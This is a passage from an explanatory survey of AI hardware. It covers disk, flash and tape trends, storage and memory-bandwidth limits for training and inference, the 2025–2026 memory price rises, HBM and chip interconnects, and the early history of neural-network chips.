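Seagate was shipping 40 TB HAMR drives by March 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Seagate CCO says storage price hikes are ‘the new normal’* reports that versions of up to 44 TB were going to two cloud companies. Seagate had earlier planned 50 TB drives for 2026. According to MarketBeat's *Seagate Technology Sees Widening Storage Gap, Plans Bigger Buybacks*, all the major cloud providers had approved Seagate's HAMR drives with 3 TB per platter by late November, but only two had approved the version with 4 TB per platter.

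### Disks, flash and tape since 2012

Flash, the memory in solid-state drives (SSDs), holds bits as electric charge in cells on a chip. Tape uses magnetic grains, as disks do, on a long ribbon that must wind to the right place before a drive can read it. Lauhoff and Shahidi compare all three for 2012–2025:

| | Flash (NAND) | Hard disk | Tape (LTO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density in 2025, gigabits per square inch | 18,600 | 2,130 | 20 |
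| Annual change in density | +31% | +8.5% | +19% |
| Cost per terabyte in 2025 | $70 | $15 | $2 |
| Annual change in cost | −17% | −13% | −14% |
| Shipments in 2025, exabytes (millions of terabytes) | 1,000 | 1,645 | 177 (in 2024) |
| Annual change in shipments | +32% | +12% | +11% (to 2024) |

The density figures are for the densest product on sale. For flash and disks, cost is the industry's revenue divided by the capacity it shipped. For tape, cost is the price of the cheapest cartridge per terabyte of compressed data. This excludes the drive that reads the cartridge, so the $2 figure understates the cost of tape for anyone with little data to store.

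A chart in the survey shows disk density growing about 11% a year, compared with 8.5% in its table. Over 13 years, density would multiply by 2.9 at the lower rate and 3.9 at the higher one. The chart's rate may cover a longer period, since *Library of Congress Storage Architecture Meeting 2026* (DSHR's Blog, 2026) describes it as the trend since about 2010. Both rates are a quarter or less of the rate that Kryder's law described.

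The fall in disk prices has slowed less than the growth in density. According to the Computer History Museum's *The Storage Engine* (2015), a gigabyte of disk cost $10 million in 1956 and less than five cents by about 2014. That is a fall of about 28% a year, compared with 13% recently. If the cost of a square inch of disk had stayed the same, density growth of 8.5% a year would have cut the cost per terabyte by only 8% a year. Part of the difference is probably because laptops have moved to flash and disk makers now sell mostly large data-centre drives, which cost less per terabyte than small ones.

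Flash has improved faster because manufacturers can stack cells vertically and store several bits in each, while a disk has only one recording layer per surface. But extra layers take extra manufacturing steps, so the cost of flash has fallen more slowly than its density has risen. The annual rates imply that flash cost about 8.6 times as much per terabyte as disk in 2012 and 4.7 times as much in 2025. Because disks are still cheaper, they hold most data. *Hard Disk Unexpectedly Not Dead* (DSHR's Blog, 2025) reports that a Western Digital speaker put their share of installed data-centre capacity at 81%.

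Tape stores data at a density that disks passed more than twenty years ago, so its grains are still far from the thermal limit. A cartridge makes up for the low density with a very large surface, and the newest cartridges hold 40 TB, according to ITPro's *Magnetic tape is going strong in the age of AI* (2025).

### How long it takes to read a full disk

Hard-disk capacity has grown much faster than read speed. When designers halve the length and width of each bit, a platter holds four times as much data, but only twice as many bits pass under the head in each rotation. At the same rotation speed, reading the whole surface therefore takes twice as long.

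Real drives have followed this pattern and somewhat exceeded it. Seagate's drawings show a bit 803 nanometres wide and 80 nanometres long at 10 gigabits per square inch, and one 21 nanometres wide and 10 nanometres long at 3 terabits per square inch. Tracks became 38 times narrower, but bits only 8 times shorter. At the same rotation speed, a surface with the smaller bits holds about 300 times as much data and takes 38 times as long to read.

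The next table gives the result for whole drives. The 1956 figures come from *History of IBM magnetic disk drives*. The later speeds are rounded maximum rates for typical drives, and the last row assumes that a 40 TB drive reads about as fast as Seagate's 30 TB HAMR model.

| Year | Capacity | Maximum read speed | Time to read it all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 5 million characters | 8,800 characters/s | 9.5 minutes |
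| About 1995 | 4.3 GB | 9 MB/s | 8 minutes |
| 2010 | 2 TB | 140 MB/s | 4 hours |
| 2026 | 40 TB | 275 MB/s | 40 hours |

Between about 1995 and 2026, hard-disk capacity rose about 9,000-fold but read speed only about 30-fold, so reading a whole drive now takes much longer. It takes longer than the drive's top read speed would suggest, because a drive reads more slowly near the centre of the platter, where each track is shorter. Extra platters don't increase read speed, since most drives read with one head at a time.

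Finding a piece of data has sped up even less. The head must move to the right track and wait for the data to rotate under it. At 7,200 revolutions per minute, a common speed since the 1990s, the wait averages 4.2 milliseconds, and moving the head usually takes longer. A drive can therefore make only about 100 scattered reads a second. If each read fetches 100 kilobytes, that is 10 MB/s, less than a twentieth of the speed of one continuous read.

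### What AI systems keep in storage

Text for training takes up little space, far less than images or video. The 63 TB dataset behind the Apertus model would fit on two 40 TB disks. If a run goes through it once in 30 days, it needs an average of only 24 MB/s, which one disk could supply by reading continuously. However, training programs usually shuffle the data, which leads to many small scattered reads, and disks are slowest at those. Demand also comes in bursts. Lablup's cluster drew 230 GB/s when a run started, which would take more than 800 disks reading continuously, or about 23,000 disks making scattered reads of 100 kilobytes. Operators therefore often copy the data to flash or DRAM first.

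Checkpoints put a different load on storage. A common training method keeps about 14 bytes per parameter, with 2 for the weight and 12 for a more precise copy of it and two running averages, so a checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model is about 1 TB. Writing it would take one disk an hour, or 100 disks in parallel about 36 seconds.

If the GPUs wait for each write, frequent checkpoints waste time, but rare ones lose more work when a machine fails. A rule that John Young published in 1974 gives the best interval approximately:

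interval = √(2 × write time × average time between failures)

If writing a checkpoint takes 36 seconds and a failure occurs every 10 hours, the best interval between checkpoints is about 27 minutes. Writing checkpoints then takes about 2.2% of the run, and repeating lost work takes another 2.2%. Storage ten times as fast would cut the total from 4.5% to 1.4%. Many operators avoid most of the wait by copying the checkpoint to DRAM first and writing it to storage while training continues. The delay from reloading after a failure is harder to avoid, because the GPUs are idle until the data arrives.

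Chatbots and AI agents have added a third use, cached context. While a model reads a conversation, it computes intermediate results for every token, called the KV cache, and uses them again to generate each new token. If the operator saves the cache, the model doesn't have to reread the conversation when the user returns. For Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, the cache takes up about 0.33 MB per token at 16-bit precision, or 33 GB for a conversation of 100,000 tokens. The flash card in Ma and Patterson's comparison, at 4 GB/s, could read this cache in about 8 seconds, while a single disk would take two minutes. Recomputing it takes at least 28 seconds on a chip that achieves 500 trillion FLOP/s, so flash saves time, but disks do so only if the operator spreads the data over many of them.

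ServerNews' *Seagate заранее распродала все накопители вплоть до 2028 года* quotes Seagate as saying that cloud companies are spreading such caches across memory, flash and disk. Seagate has an interest in this account, but the market research firm TrendForce also sees demand moving from training models to using them. TrendForce expects the flash capacity that data centres buy in SSDs to grow by more than 80% in 2026, according to 聯合新聞網's *集邦：AI Server增量需求支撐第4季記憶體合約價漲勢 DRAM季增10-15%*.

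### The price rises of 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 buyers faced waits of more than a year for large data-centre disks. DSHR's Blog quotes the journalist Zak Killian, who blamed demand from AI and said disk makers had reportedly done little to expand their factories in a decade. Cloud companies turned to flash instead, but flash makers also had little spare supply because they had cut production earlier that year to support prices. TrendForce forecast that flash prices would rise 5–10% in the last quarter of 2025, according to Evertiq's *NAND flash prices to rise 5–10% in 4Q25* (2025). It forecast a rise of 85–90% for the next quarter, according to Evertiq's *AI server build-outs drive NAND revenue up 23.8% in 4Q25* (2026).

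Disk prices rose more for some buyers than for others. In South Korean shops, prices of large disks rose as much as twofold between November 2025 and February 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI 시대, HDD도 부족하다... 고용량 제품 가격 급등*. Seagate sells mostly to data centres under long contracts, and its prices rose much less. In the quarter reported in July 2026, its revenue was 48.5% higher than a year before and the capacity it shipped was 34% higher, so revenue per terabyte rose about 11%, to $16.70. Before these increases, the industry's average price had been falling by 13% a year.

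Flash prices rose far more. Multiplayer.it's *Memorie NAND, ricavi quintuplicati in un anno* cites figures from Counterpoint Research, another market research firm, showing that industry revenue rose almost 400% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while capacity grew 14%. The price per bit was therefore about 4.4 times its level a year earlier, which undid roughly eight years of decline at the earlier rate of 17% a year. If the 2025 prices above rose as much as flash prices and Seagate's disk prices did, flash would cost about 18 times as much per terabyte as disk, compared with less than 5 times before.

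TrendForce expects flash prices to start falling in early 2027 because Chinese cloud companies have cut their orders by more than American ones have added, according to Asianet Newsable's *SNDK Stock Falls Overnight*. Counterpoint expects supply to stay tight through 2027 because most new factory capacity will arrive in 2029 or later, according to UA.News' *Global NAND revenue rose 23% in the third quarter of 2026*. Prices for immediate delivery had already dropped by more than 20% in November, which supports TrendForce's forecast. But those prices come from distributors clearing their stock, and the largest AI buyers have multi-year contracts.

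Disk supply depends more directly on density. iXBT's *Seagate расписала производство жёстких дисков на 2028 год* (2026) reports that by October 2026 Seagate had allocated most of its 2028 output of data-centre drives, and that it considers higher density a better investment than making more drives. The company expects the total capacity it ships to grow by around 25% a year for the next two to three years. If it keeps making about the same number of drives, the average capacity per drive must grow at that rate too, about three times as fast as disk density grew between 2012 and 2025.

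## Why did memory fall behind computation?

Designers can add arithmetic units wherever a chip has room, but the data for them has to arrive over a limited number of wires, from memory cells that are hard to shrink and respond about as slowly as they did twenty years ago. Arithmetic has therefore improved much faster than memory, just as disks gained capacity faster than reading speed. The gap matters most when an accelerator reads from its main memory. An accelerator that generates one chatbot reply at a time can end up using less than 1% of its arithmetic speed.

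### The 1995 argument

In 1990 the computer scientist John Ousterhout warned that memory bandwidth was not keeping up with processors. William Wulf and Sally McKee named the problem the memory wall in 1995. Their argument was about the cache, a small, fast memory on the processor chip that keeps copies of data the program is likely to need. When the program needs data that isn't in the cache, the processor has to fetch it from DRAM, which takes much longer.

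In *AI and Memory Wall*, Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024) retell the argument with an example in which the cache holds 80% of the data and the other 20%, or one item in five, must come from DRAM. If the processor does one operation per cycle and an item from DRAM takes more than five cycles to arrive, the processor finishes its other work and waits. Beyond that point, a faster processor does not shorten the job.

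The average time to get a piece of data is

t = p·t_c + (1 − p)·t_m

where p is the share of requests that the cache can answer, t_c is the time the cache takes and t_m is the time DRAM takes. Suppose p is 99%, the cache takes one cycle and DRAM takes 100. The average is 0.99 + 1 = 1.99 cycles. If engineers make the processor and its cache ten times faster and leave DRAM alone, the average falls to 0.099 + 1 = 1.099 of the old cycles. The new processor computes ten times as fast but gets its data only 1.8 times as fast.

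Wulf and McKee pointed out that processors and DRAM were both improving exponentially but at different rates, so the gap between them was also growing exponentially. For a single processor core, this forecast held for only about ten years. Once clock speeds levelled off in the mid-2000s, a DRAM access of 100 nanoseconds stayed at about 300 cycles. But chipmakers added more cores, and later GPUs with thousands of arithmetic units, which all needed data at once, so bandwidth became a bigger problem than latency.

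Gholami and colleagues measured the gap over 20 years, starting with the Silicon Graphics machine that trained LeNet-5 in 1998. The doubling times are calculated from their growth rates.

| | Growth every two years | Growth over 20 years | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak FLOP/s of server hardware | 3.0× | 60,000× | 1.3 years |
| DRAM bandwidth | 1.6× | 100× | 2.9 years |
| Interconnect bandwidth | 1.4× | 30× | 4.1 years |

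To keep all its arithmetic units busy, a chip now has to do about 600 times as many operations on each byte it fetches as the 1998 machine did. This figure somewhat overstates the change because part of the growth in FLOP/s came from shorter number formats. A 16-bit number takes up half as many bytes as a 32-bit one, so the count of numbers that memory delivers per second has grown more than the count of bytes.

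### Why capacity, bandwidth and latency improve separately

A DRAM chip stores each bit as electric charge in a capacitor, with a transistor as a switch. These cells form a grid. To read bits, the chip puts a voltage on a wire that runs along one row, which turns on thousands of transistors at once. Each capacitor in the row then shares its charge with a long wire running down its column, and an amplifier at the end of the column detects whether the voltage on that wire rose or fell slightly. The chip then sends the requested bits to the processor and restores the charge in the row.

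Capacity depends on how many cells fit on a chip. Bandwidth depends on how many wires lead to the processor and how fast each one carries bits. Opening one row yields thousands of bits, so designers can raise bandwidth without making the cells faster. Latency depends mostly on how long it takes to charge the long wires inside the chip and amplify a weak signal. Shrinking the chip does little to reduce latency, because thinner wires have more resistance. Shorter columns would respond sooner, but the chip would need more of them, each with its own amplifier, so it would hold fewer bits for the same money.

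The bandwidth of ordinary memory modules has grown many times over, while their latency has barely changed. A DDR-400 module from the early 2000s moved 3.2 GB/s and took about 15 nanoseconds to deliver data from a row that was already open. A DDR5 module moves 51 GB/s, 16 times as much, but takes about as long to deliver that data. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm that runs daily speed tests, reports in its *InferenceX Articles* that GPU memory bandwidth rises two- to threefold with each generation, while latency has not improved.

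Bandwidth also lags because the connections to memory run along the edges of the chip. When transistors shrink, more arithmetic units fit in the same area, but the edges don't get any longer. The circuits that drive the connections shrink less than transistors do, because they have to send signals through wires outside the chip. A larger share of the gain in bandwidth therefore has to come from making each wire faster.

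Gholami and colleagues argue that some of the imbalance was a choice, because accelerator designers gave up cache to increase peak arithmetic speed. They say this is why CPUs can still beat GPUs on jobs limited by memory bandwidth. But more cache would do little for a large language model. The H100 has a 50 MB shared cache, while the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 GB at 16 bits each. The chip reads all of those weights for every token, so by the time it needs a weight again, other weights have replaced it in the cache.

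### Why DRAM cells became hard to shrink

Before a DRAM chip reads a cell, it charges the column wire to half the supply voltage V. Connecting the cell then moves the voltage of the wire up or down by

signal = (V/2) · C_cell / (C_cell + C_wire)

where C_cell and C_wire are the capacitances of the cell and the wire. With V at 1.1 volts, a cell of 10 femtofarads and a wire of 40, which are round numbers for illustration, the signal is 0.11 volts. Halving the capacitance of the cell cuts it to 0.06 volts, which is harder to tell from electrical noise. A full cell of 10 femtofarads holds only about 70,000 more electrons than an empty one.

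A smaller cell has to keep nearly the same capacitance. Capacitance rises with the area of the capacitor's plates and falls with the thickness of the insulator between them. Manufacturers kept the area up by building the capacitor upwards, and it is now a cylinder dozens of times as tall as it is wide. With each generation it gets harder to etch straight holes for these cylinders and to keep the cylinders from leaning into each other. A thinner insulator would also raise the capacitance, but it would leak more charge.

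DRAM cells normally leak some charge, so the chip reads and rewrites every cell, typically every 32 or 64 milliseconds, before the charge drains away. Smaller cells leave less margin for leakage, and packing them closer together means that opening one row many times in quick succession can flip bits in neighbouring rows. DRAM cells are also harder to stack in layers than flash cells, because each one needs a bulky capacitor and a transistor that hardly leaks.

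From the 1970s to the mid-1990s, manufacturers quadrupled the capacity of a DRAM chip about every three years. The most recent quadrupling, from 8 to 32 gigabits, took about ten years and ended around 2024.

The fall in memory prices slowed too. AI Impacts found that the price of a gigabyte of DRAM fell about 37% a year between 1957 and 2020, or tenfold every five years. From 2010 onwards it fell about 15% a year, a rate at which a tenfold drop takes about 14 years. Physics may not fully explain the slowdown. Several DRAM makers went bankrupt or merged around that time, and three companies, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, now make nearly all DRAM. Prices also swing so widely between glut and shortage that a rate measured over ten years depends heavily on the starting year.

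### Operations per byte

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program does divided by the number of bytes it moves to or from memory. It gives a simple upper limit on speed:

achievable FLOP/s = the smaller of peak FLOP/s and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

Epoch AI lists the H100 at about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second and 3.3 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, or about 300 operations per byte. A program that does fewer operations per byte than this cannot keep the H100's arithmetic units busy.

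One layer of a language model might have weights that form a table of 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns. To produce one token, the chip multiplies this table by a list of 8,192 numbers. Each 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and is used in two operations, one multiplication and one addition, so the arithmetic intensity is about 1 operation per byte. At that intensity, memory can supply enough data for 3.3 trillion operations per second, a third of 1% of what the chip could do.

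Shorter number formats speed up the reply but leave the chip just as idle. With 8-bit weights, the same layer has half as many bytes to read, so the token arrives twice as fast and the arithmetic intensity rises to 2 operations per byte. But the H100 can do about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it now needs about 600 operations per byte to stay fully busy, and the layer still uses a third of 1% of the chip's computing capacity.

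Gholami and colleagues measured the effect by running two older language models of nearly the same size on an Intel server CPU, one text at a time. BERT-Base processes all the tokens of a text together, while GPT-2 generates them one by one. Both models needed about the same number of operations for a text of the same length, but GPT-2 was much slower because it had to fetch the weights again for every token. Prefill avoids these repeated fetches because it processes the prompt's tokens together.

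### How batching helps, and where it stops

Batching raises the arithmetic intensity because all the users share each read of the weights. With a batch of B replies and a table of n by n weights, the layer does 2n²B operations. It moves 2n² bytes of weights and 4nB bytes of inputs and results, so its arithmetic intensity is B / (1 + 2B/n). For the layer above on an H100, that gives:

| Replies generated together | Operations per byte | Share of peak arithmetic |
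|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.3% |
| 8 | 8 | 2.7% |
| 64 | 63 | 21% |
| 324 | 300 | 100% |

Up to about 320 simultaneous replies, each additional user adds almost no time, because the chip has to read the weights anyway. Beyond that, arithmetic limits the speed, and adding users slows everyone's reply. Training processes thousands of tokens at a time, well past this point, so the memory wall affects chatbots much more than it affects training.

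In practice, replies slow down well before the chip reaches its arithmetic limit, because each user also adds a cache of their own conversation. Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO* describes a public test that therefore reports two speeds for every system: tokens per second per GPU and tokens per second per user. Serving more users at once increases a GPU's total output but slows each user's replies.

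Each conversation has its own cached context (the KV cache), so users in a batch cannot share one read of it as they do with the weights. Llama 3 70B does about 8 operations on each byte of its cache regardless of the number of users, because eight of the units that compare a new token with earlier ones use the same cached numbers.

The cache also takes up memory. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of accelerator memory. The weights of this model fill 140 GB, which leaves 500 GB for the cache, at 0.33 MB per token of conversation. The last column below assumes that the memory is full and that the chips read all of it for each token at their maximum bandwidth.

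| Length of each conversation | Cache for each | Conversations that fit | Share of peak arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 0.33 GB | about 1,500 | 100% |
| 10,000 tokens | 3.3 GB | about 150 | 13% |
| 100,000 tokens | 33 GB | 15 | 3% |

The server runs out of arithmetic capacity first when questions are short, but with conversations of 100,000 tokens it runs out of memory after 15 users, and its arithmetic units sit idle 97% of the time. AI agents, which work through long tasks and keep rereading what they have done, produce many such conversations. SemiAnalysis notes that the software then has to move the data that doesn't fit in memory to DRAM and flash efficiently, or the chips sit idle even longer.

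No single balance of arithmetic and memory suits all of these jobs. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) finds that the amount of computation agents need per unit of bandwidth or capacity varies substantially with the task, the model's design and the number format. It therefore recommends combining different kinds of chips and memory in one system.

### High-bandwidth memory and its cost

HBM increases bandwidth mainly by using more wires. The DDR5 module and the HBM4 stack that Ma and Patterson compared both send 6.4 billion bits per second over each data wire, but the module has 64 such wires and the stack has 2,048. The extra wires account for the whole 32-fold difference in bandwidth. They don't make HBM respond any sooner than ordinary DRAM, because the memory cells inside are much the same.

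A circuit board has no room for thousands of wires to each memory chip. Manufacturers instead stack eight or more DRAM chips, connect them through vertical holes filled with metal, and set the stack a few millimetres from the processor on a shared base with very fine wiring. SK hynix made the first high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2013. AMD put it in a graphics card in 2015, and NVIDIA followed in 2016 with the P100, a data-centre GPU with two and a half times the memory bandwidth of the model before it.

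The next table gives the results for six NVIDIA GPUs. The memory figures for the H100 and later GPUs come from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, and the older ones come from NVIDIA's data sheets. The last column is peak dense 16-bit speed divided by memory bandwidth.

| GPU | Year | Memory | Bandwidth | Operations needed per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 16 GB | 0.73 TB/s | 29 |
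| V100 | 2017 | 16 GB | 0.9 TB/s | 139 |
| A100 | 2020 | 40 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 201 |
| H100 | 2022 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 296 |
| H200 | 2024 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 206 |
| B200 | 2024 | 180 GB | 8 TB/s | 281 |

The gap between computation and memory widened most in 2017, when NVIDIA added tensor cores and multiplied 16-bit speed about sixfold in a year. Since the H100 in 2022, memory has roughly kept pace with computation when both are measured at a constant number format, so the number of operations needed per byte to keep a chip busy has hardly changed. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, published by an investment firm, finds the gap widening with every generation. It compares a 56-fold rise in low-precision arithmetic from the A100 to the forthcoming Rubin chip with an 11-fold rise in bandwidth. But the Rubin figure is for 4-bit floating-point numbers, which the A100's tensor cores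 did not support, and 4-bit weights are also quicker to fetch.

The H200 is essentially an H100 with more memory, according to IFP, an American think tank, so comparing the two shows how much extra memory alone helps. Eight H200s have room for about 30 of the 100,000-token conversations in the earlier example, instead of 15. Each token takes a little longer because there is more cache to read, but the server's total output still rises by about 60%, with no increase in arithmetic speed.

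HBM is expensive because one bad chip can ruin a whole stack, and the drilling and bonding take extra steps. Micron has said that a gigabyte of HBM3E takes about three times as much factory capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary DDR5. The amount of HBM a processor can have is also limited by how many stacks fit along its edges.

### Links between chips

Splitting a model over several chips speeds up decode, because each chip reads only its own part of the weights, but the chips must exchange results several times per token. The standard connection inside a server, PCI Express, was not designed for these exchanges. Epoch AI found that its bandwidth on AI hardware rose from 32 GB/s in 2011 to 128 GB/s in 2023, doubling only every six years.

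NVIDIA therefore built its own links, called NVLink, to connect GPUs directly. Their bandwidth rose from 160 GB/s per GPU on the P100 in 2016 to 900 GB/s on the H100 and 1,800 GB/s on the B200, doubling every 2.3 years. That is much faster than the growth of 1.4 times every two years that Gholami and colleagues found for interconnects in general. Google also built its own links for its TPUs.

To see how much time the delay of each exchange adds, suppose a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers runs on B200s. The chips exchange results twice per layer, with an assumed delay of 10 microseconds per exchange. The table ignores the time for arithmetic.

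| B200s sharing the model | Reading weights | Exchanging results | Tokens per second for one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5 ms | 0 | 57 |
| 8 | 2.2 ms | 1.6 ms | 260 |
| 72 | 0.24 ms | 1.6 ms | 540 |

Going from 8 chips to 72 provides nine times the memory bandwidth but only doubles reply speed, because the delays stay the same. Software can shorten some of these delays. SemiAnalysis reports that TileRT, which merges all the steps for producing a token into one continuous program, reached 500 tokens per second for a single user on one B200 server.

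Fast links also reach only a limited number of chips. NVIDIA's servers connected eight GPUs this way until the company introduced the NVL72, a rack that connects 72. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* treats this rack as the standard setup for GB200 and GB300 chips. The rack uses copper cables, which can carry a signal only a metre or two at these speeds, so all 72 chips have to sit close together. The rack draws about 120 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling. Beyond the rack, the chips communicate over an ordinary data-centre network, which in Lablup's cluster has about one-eighteenth of NVLink's bandwidth per GPU in each direction.

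### Growth rates for accelerator memory

Del Sozzo and colleagues, at MIT, and Epoch AI both fitted exponential trends to the memory of AI hardware. Their doubling times differ noticeably:

| Dataset | Memory capacity | Memory bandwidth | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, fastest GPU of each year, 2007–2025 | 2.7 years | 2.7 years | 1.3 years (16-bit) |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, all NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 3.3–3.4 years | 3.3–3.4 years | 1.4 years (16-bit) |
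| Epoch AI, 47 accelerators, 2010–2023 | 4.0 years | 4.1 years | 2.3 years (32-bit) |

The growth rates differ partly because they cover different chips. The fastest GPU of each year has used HBM since 2016, but many of NVIDIA's other data-centre cards still use GDDR, a cheaper memory made for graphics, which lowers the average. Epoch AI's list adds chips from other companies and some desktop cards that researchers used. It also ends in 2023, before the H200 and the Blackwell chips, with much larger memories, came out. Its 90% intervals, three to six years for capacity and three to five for bandwidth, include the rates for all of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs but not those for the fastest ones.

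Despite these differences, memory bandwidth takes roughly twice as long to double as arithmetic in every row and in the figures from Gholami and colleagues. For the fastest GPUs, 16-bit operations per byte of bandwidth have grown 30% a year on average. Most of that growth came from a few large steps, above all the arrival of tensor cores, as the table of six GPUs shows. Del Sozzo and colleagues also find that HBM held down the ratio of 32-bit operations to bandwidth from 2016 to 2019, until NVIDIA's tensor cores also started to handle 32-bit numbers.

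Much of the growth in memory has come from spending more on each GPU. Among the fastest GPUs, capacity per dollar of launch price rose only 5.8% a year and bandwidth per dollar 5.6%. At that rate, bandwidth per dollar takes nearly 13 years to double. These prices are not adjusted for inflation, so the real improvement was somewhat faster, but still slow.

### Costs and shortage in 2026

Memory is now the largest cost in building an AI chip. Epoch AI estimated what NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon spent on the parts of their accelerators, and found these shares:

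| Component | Early 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | 52% | 63% |
| Packaging (mounting processor and memory together) | 19% | 15% |
| Processor chips | 14% | 13% |
| Other parts | 15% | 10% |

The companies spent almost five times as much on memory as on the processors that do the arithmetic. Total spending on parts rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Contract prices are private, so the estimates are based on analyst reports and company filings. If only the price of memory is uncertain, memory's share of spending was between 48% and 56% at the start and between 60% and 67% at the end, so it appears to have risen. The ranges would overlap only if the estimates for all the other parts were also wrong, in opposite directions at the two dates.

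AI chips took more than 90% of all the HBM produced in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Manufacturers therefore had almost no HBM to divert from other customers when demand outgrew production, and prices jumped in early 2026. HBM and ordinary DRAM are made in the same factories, and a gigabyte of HBM takes up about three times as much capacity, so the shortage spread to memory for PCs and servers. Micron had already announced in December 2025 that it would stop selling Crucial-brand memory to consumers in order to supply data centres. TrendForce expected DRAM contract prices to rise by another 10–15% in the last quarter of 2026. NVIDIA's older Hopper and newer Blackwell chips also compete for much of the same HBM, so making more of one can mean making fewer of the other, according to IFP.

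Even so, the combined memory bandwidth of the AI chips shipped since 2022 has grown 4.1-fold a year, to about 70 million terabytes per second, equal to about 21 million H100s. Epoch AI estimated this by multiplying the number of chips shipped by the bandwidth of each type of chip. NVIDIA reports H100 and H200 sales together, so Epoch AI estimated the split using a model based on six public clues, such as trade reports and remarks by the company's chief executive. Assuming other plausible versions of each chip gave growth rates between 4.0-fold and 4.5-fold a year. Since the bandwidth of the best GPU grows about 30% a year, most of the increase came from buying more chips. Some of the chips counted may be in warehouses or have already failed.

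### The Inference Performance Index

Total bandwidth is only a rough measure of how many users the world's chips can serve, because memory capacity and the links between chips matter too. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an alternative, the Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many requests from AI agents a chip can handle at once. Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes the index as going beyond FLOP/s to include memory and communication between chips. Each modeled request has 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones, so the result depends heavily on memory.

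According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the capacity of all AI chips sold so far grew 4.6-fold by this measure between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026 (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1), while their peak speed for 8-bit operations grew only 2.6-fold. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips made up about 73% of the capacity for agents but 50% of the peak arithmetic. One GB300 has the same capacity for agents as eight H200s.

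Faster memory alone cannot explain an eightfold gain, because the GB300 has only 1.7 times the bandwidth of the H200 and about twice the capacity. Much of the rest probably comes from 4-bit arithmetic and from the links between 72 chips. Suppose a model's weights take up 500 GB. Eight H200s have 1,128 GB in total, which leaves 79 GB per chip for cached context. A rack of 72 GB300s with 288 GB each also needs only one copy of the weights, which leaves about 280 GB per chip, or 3.6 times as much.

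NVIDIA claims an even larger gain for the same two products, saying that the GB300 rack serves up to 20 times as many coding agents per megawatt as the H200 in a test designed by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. That figure is the maximum for one model at one required reply speed. It also includes gains from new software and 4-bit arithmetic, so it doesn't isolate the contribution of the memory or the links.

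The index is calculated from chip specifications and leaves out how mature a chip's software is. When Epoch AI checked it against the language model Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved about half the predicted speed. If older chips fall short by a similar proportion, the growth rate still holds, but if their software brings them closer to their predicted speeds, the GB300's advantage is less than eightfold. Epoch AI also expects growth to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity for agents as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6-fold growth of the whole stock. NVIDIA's next step, from the GB300 to the Rubin generation's VR200, should raise the capacity of each GPU about 2.2-fold.

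## How did AI come to run on GPUs and purpose-built chips?

Engineers were building chips for neural networks by the late 1980s. Few of these chips succeeded commercially, because they cost a lot to develop, had few buyers, and soon lost their lead to ordinary processors, which got about 50% faster every year. Graphics chips avoided most of these problems because video gamers had already paid for their development. By about 2009, researchers were using these chips to train neural networks many times faster than on CPUs. Google and others designed chips purely for neural networks once those networks were part of large commercial services.

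### The neural-network chips of the 1990s

Intel's ETANN chip, from 1989, stored 10,240 weights as electric charge, much as flash memory stores data, and did its arithmetic with analog circuits. Each input was a voltage, each weight produced a current proportional to the input times the weight, and the currents added up on a shared wire. This takes far fewer transistors than digital multiplication, but the currents vary with temperature and from chip to chip, so the results are accurate to only a few bits. Bell Labs' ANNA chip, from 1991, combined analog multiplication with digital inputs and outputs. It used 6-bit weights and could recognize about 1,000 handwritten digits a second with a LeNet-type network.

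Other designs were fully digital. Each CNAPS chip, from Adaptive Solutions, had 64 multipliers that carried out the same instruction on different numbers. *Neurocomputing hardware* (Hammerstrom and Rehfuss, 1993) presents CNAPS, ETANN and a character-recognition chip from Synaptics as commercial examples.

A group at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley ran into most of the difficulties with such hardware. McLellan (2018), in *Accelerating AI*, reports a talk by one of its members, Krste Asanović. The group's first machine, the Ring Array Processor, used up to 40 standard signal processors to train neural networks for speech recognition. It cost over $100,000, too much to give one to each researcher. The group then began designing a custom chip, but before it was ready, the speech researchers switched to a new kind of network that needed a different chip. The group scrapped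 a second, programmable design because it was too hard to write software for. It also found that speech recognition programs spent much of their time on tasks outside the neural network, such as preparing the sound signal. By Amdahl's law, a chip that sped up only the network could not speed up the whole program very much.

The group settled on a conventional processor with an added vector unit, which performs one operation on many numbers at once. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that this chip, the T0, ran neural networks 25 times as fast as a SPARC-20 workstation and trained them 20 times as fast. The group built 35 boards with the chip in 1995 and last used one in 2004.

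*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) attributes the failure of these early efforts to the cost of custom chips, the lack of shared software, and the absence of a consumer market large enough to pay for both. Ordinary PCs were also catching up with custom chips. In 1997 Intel added the MMX instructions to its processors, which let them process several small integers at once. Intel meant the instructions mainly for video and sound, but they could also do much of the arithmetic that neural networks needed. By then neural networks had gone out of fashion, which left even fewer buyers for custom chips.

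### How long a special chip keeps its lead

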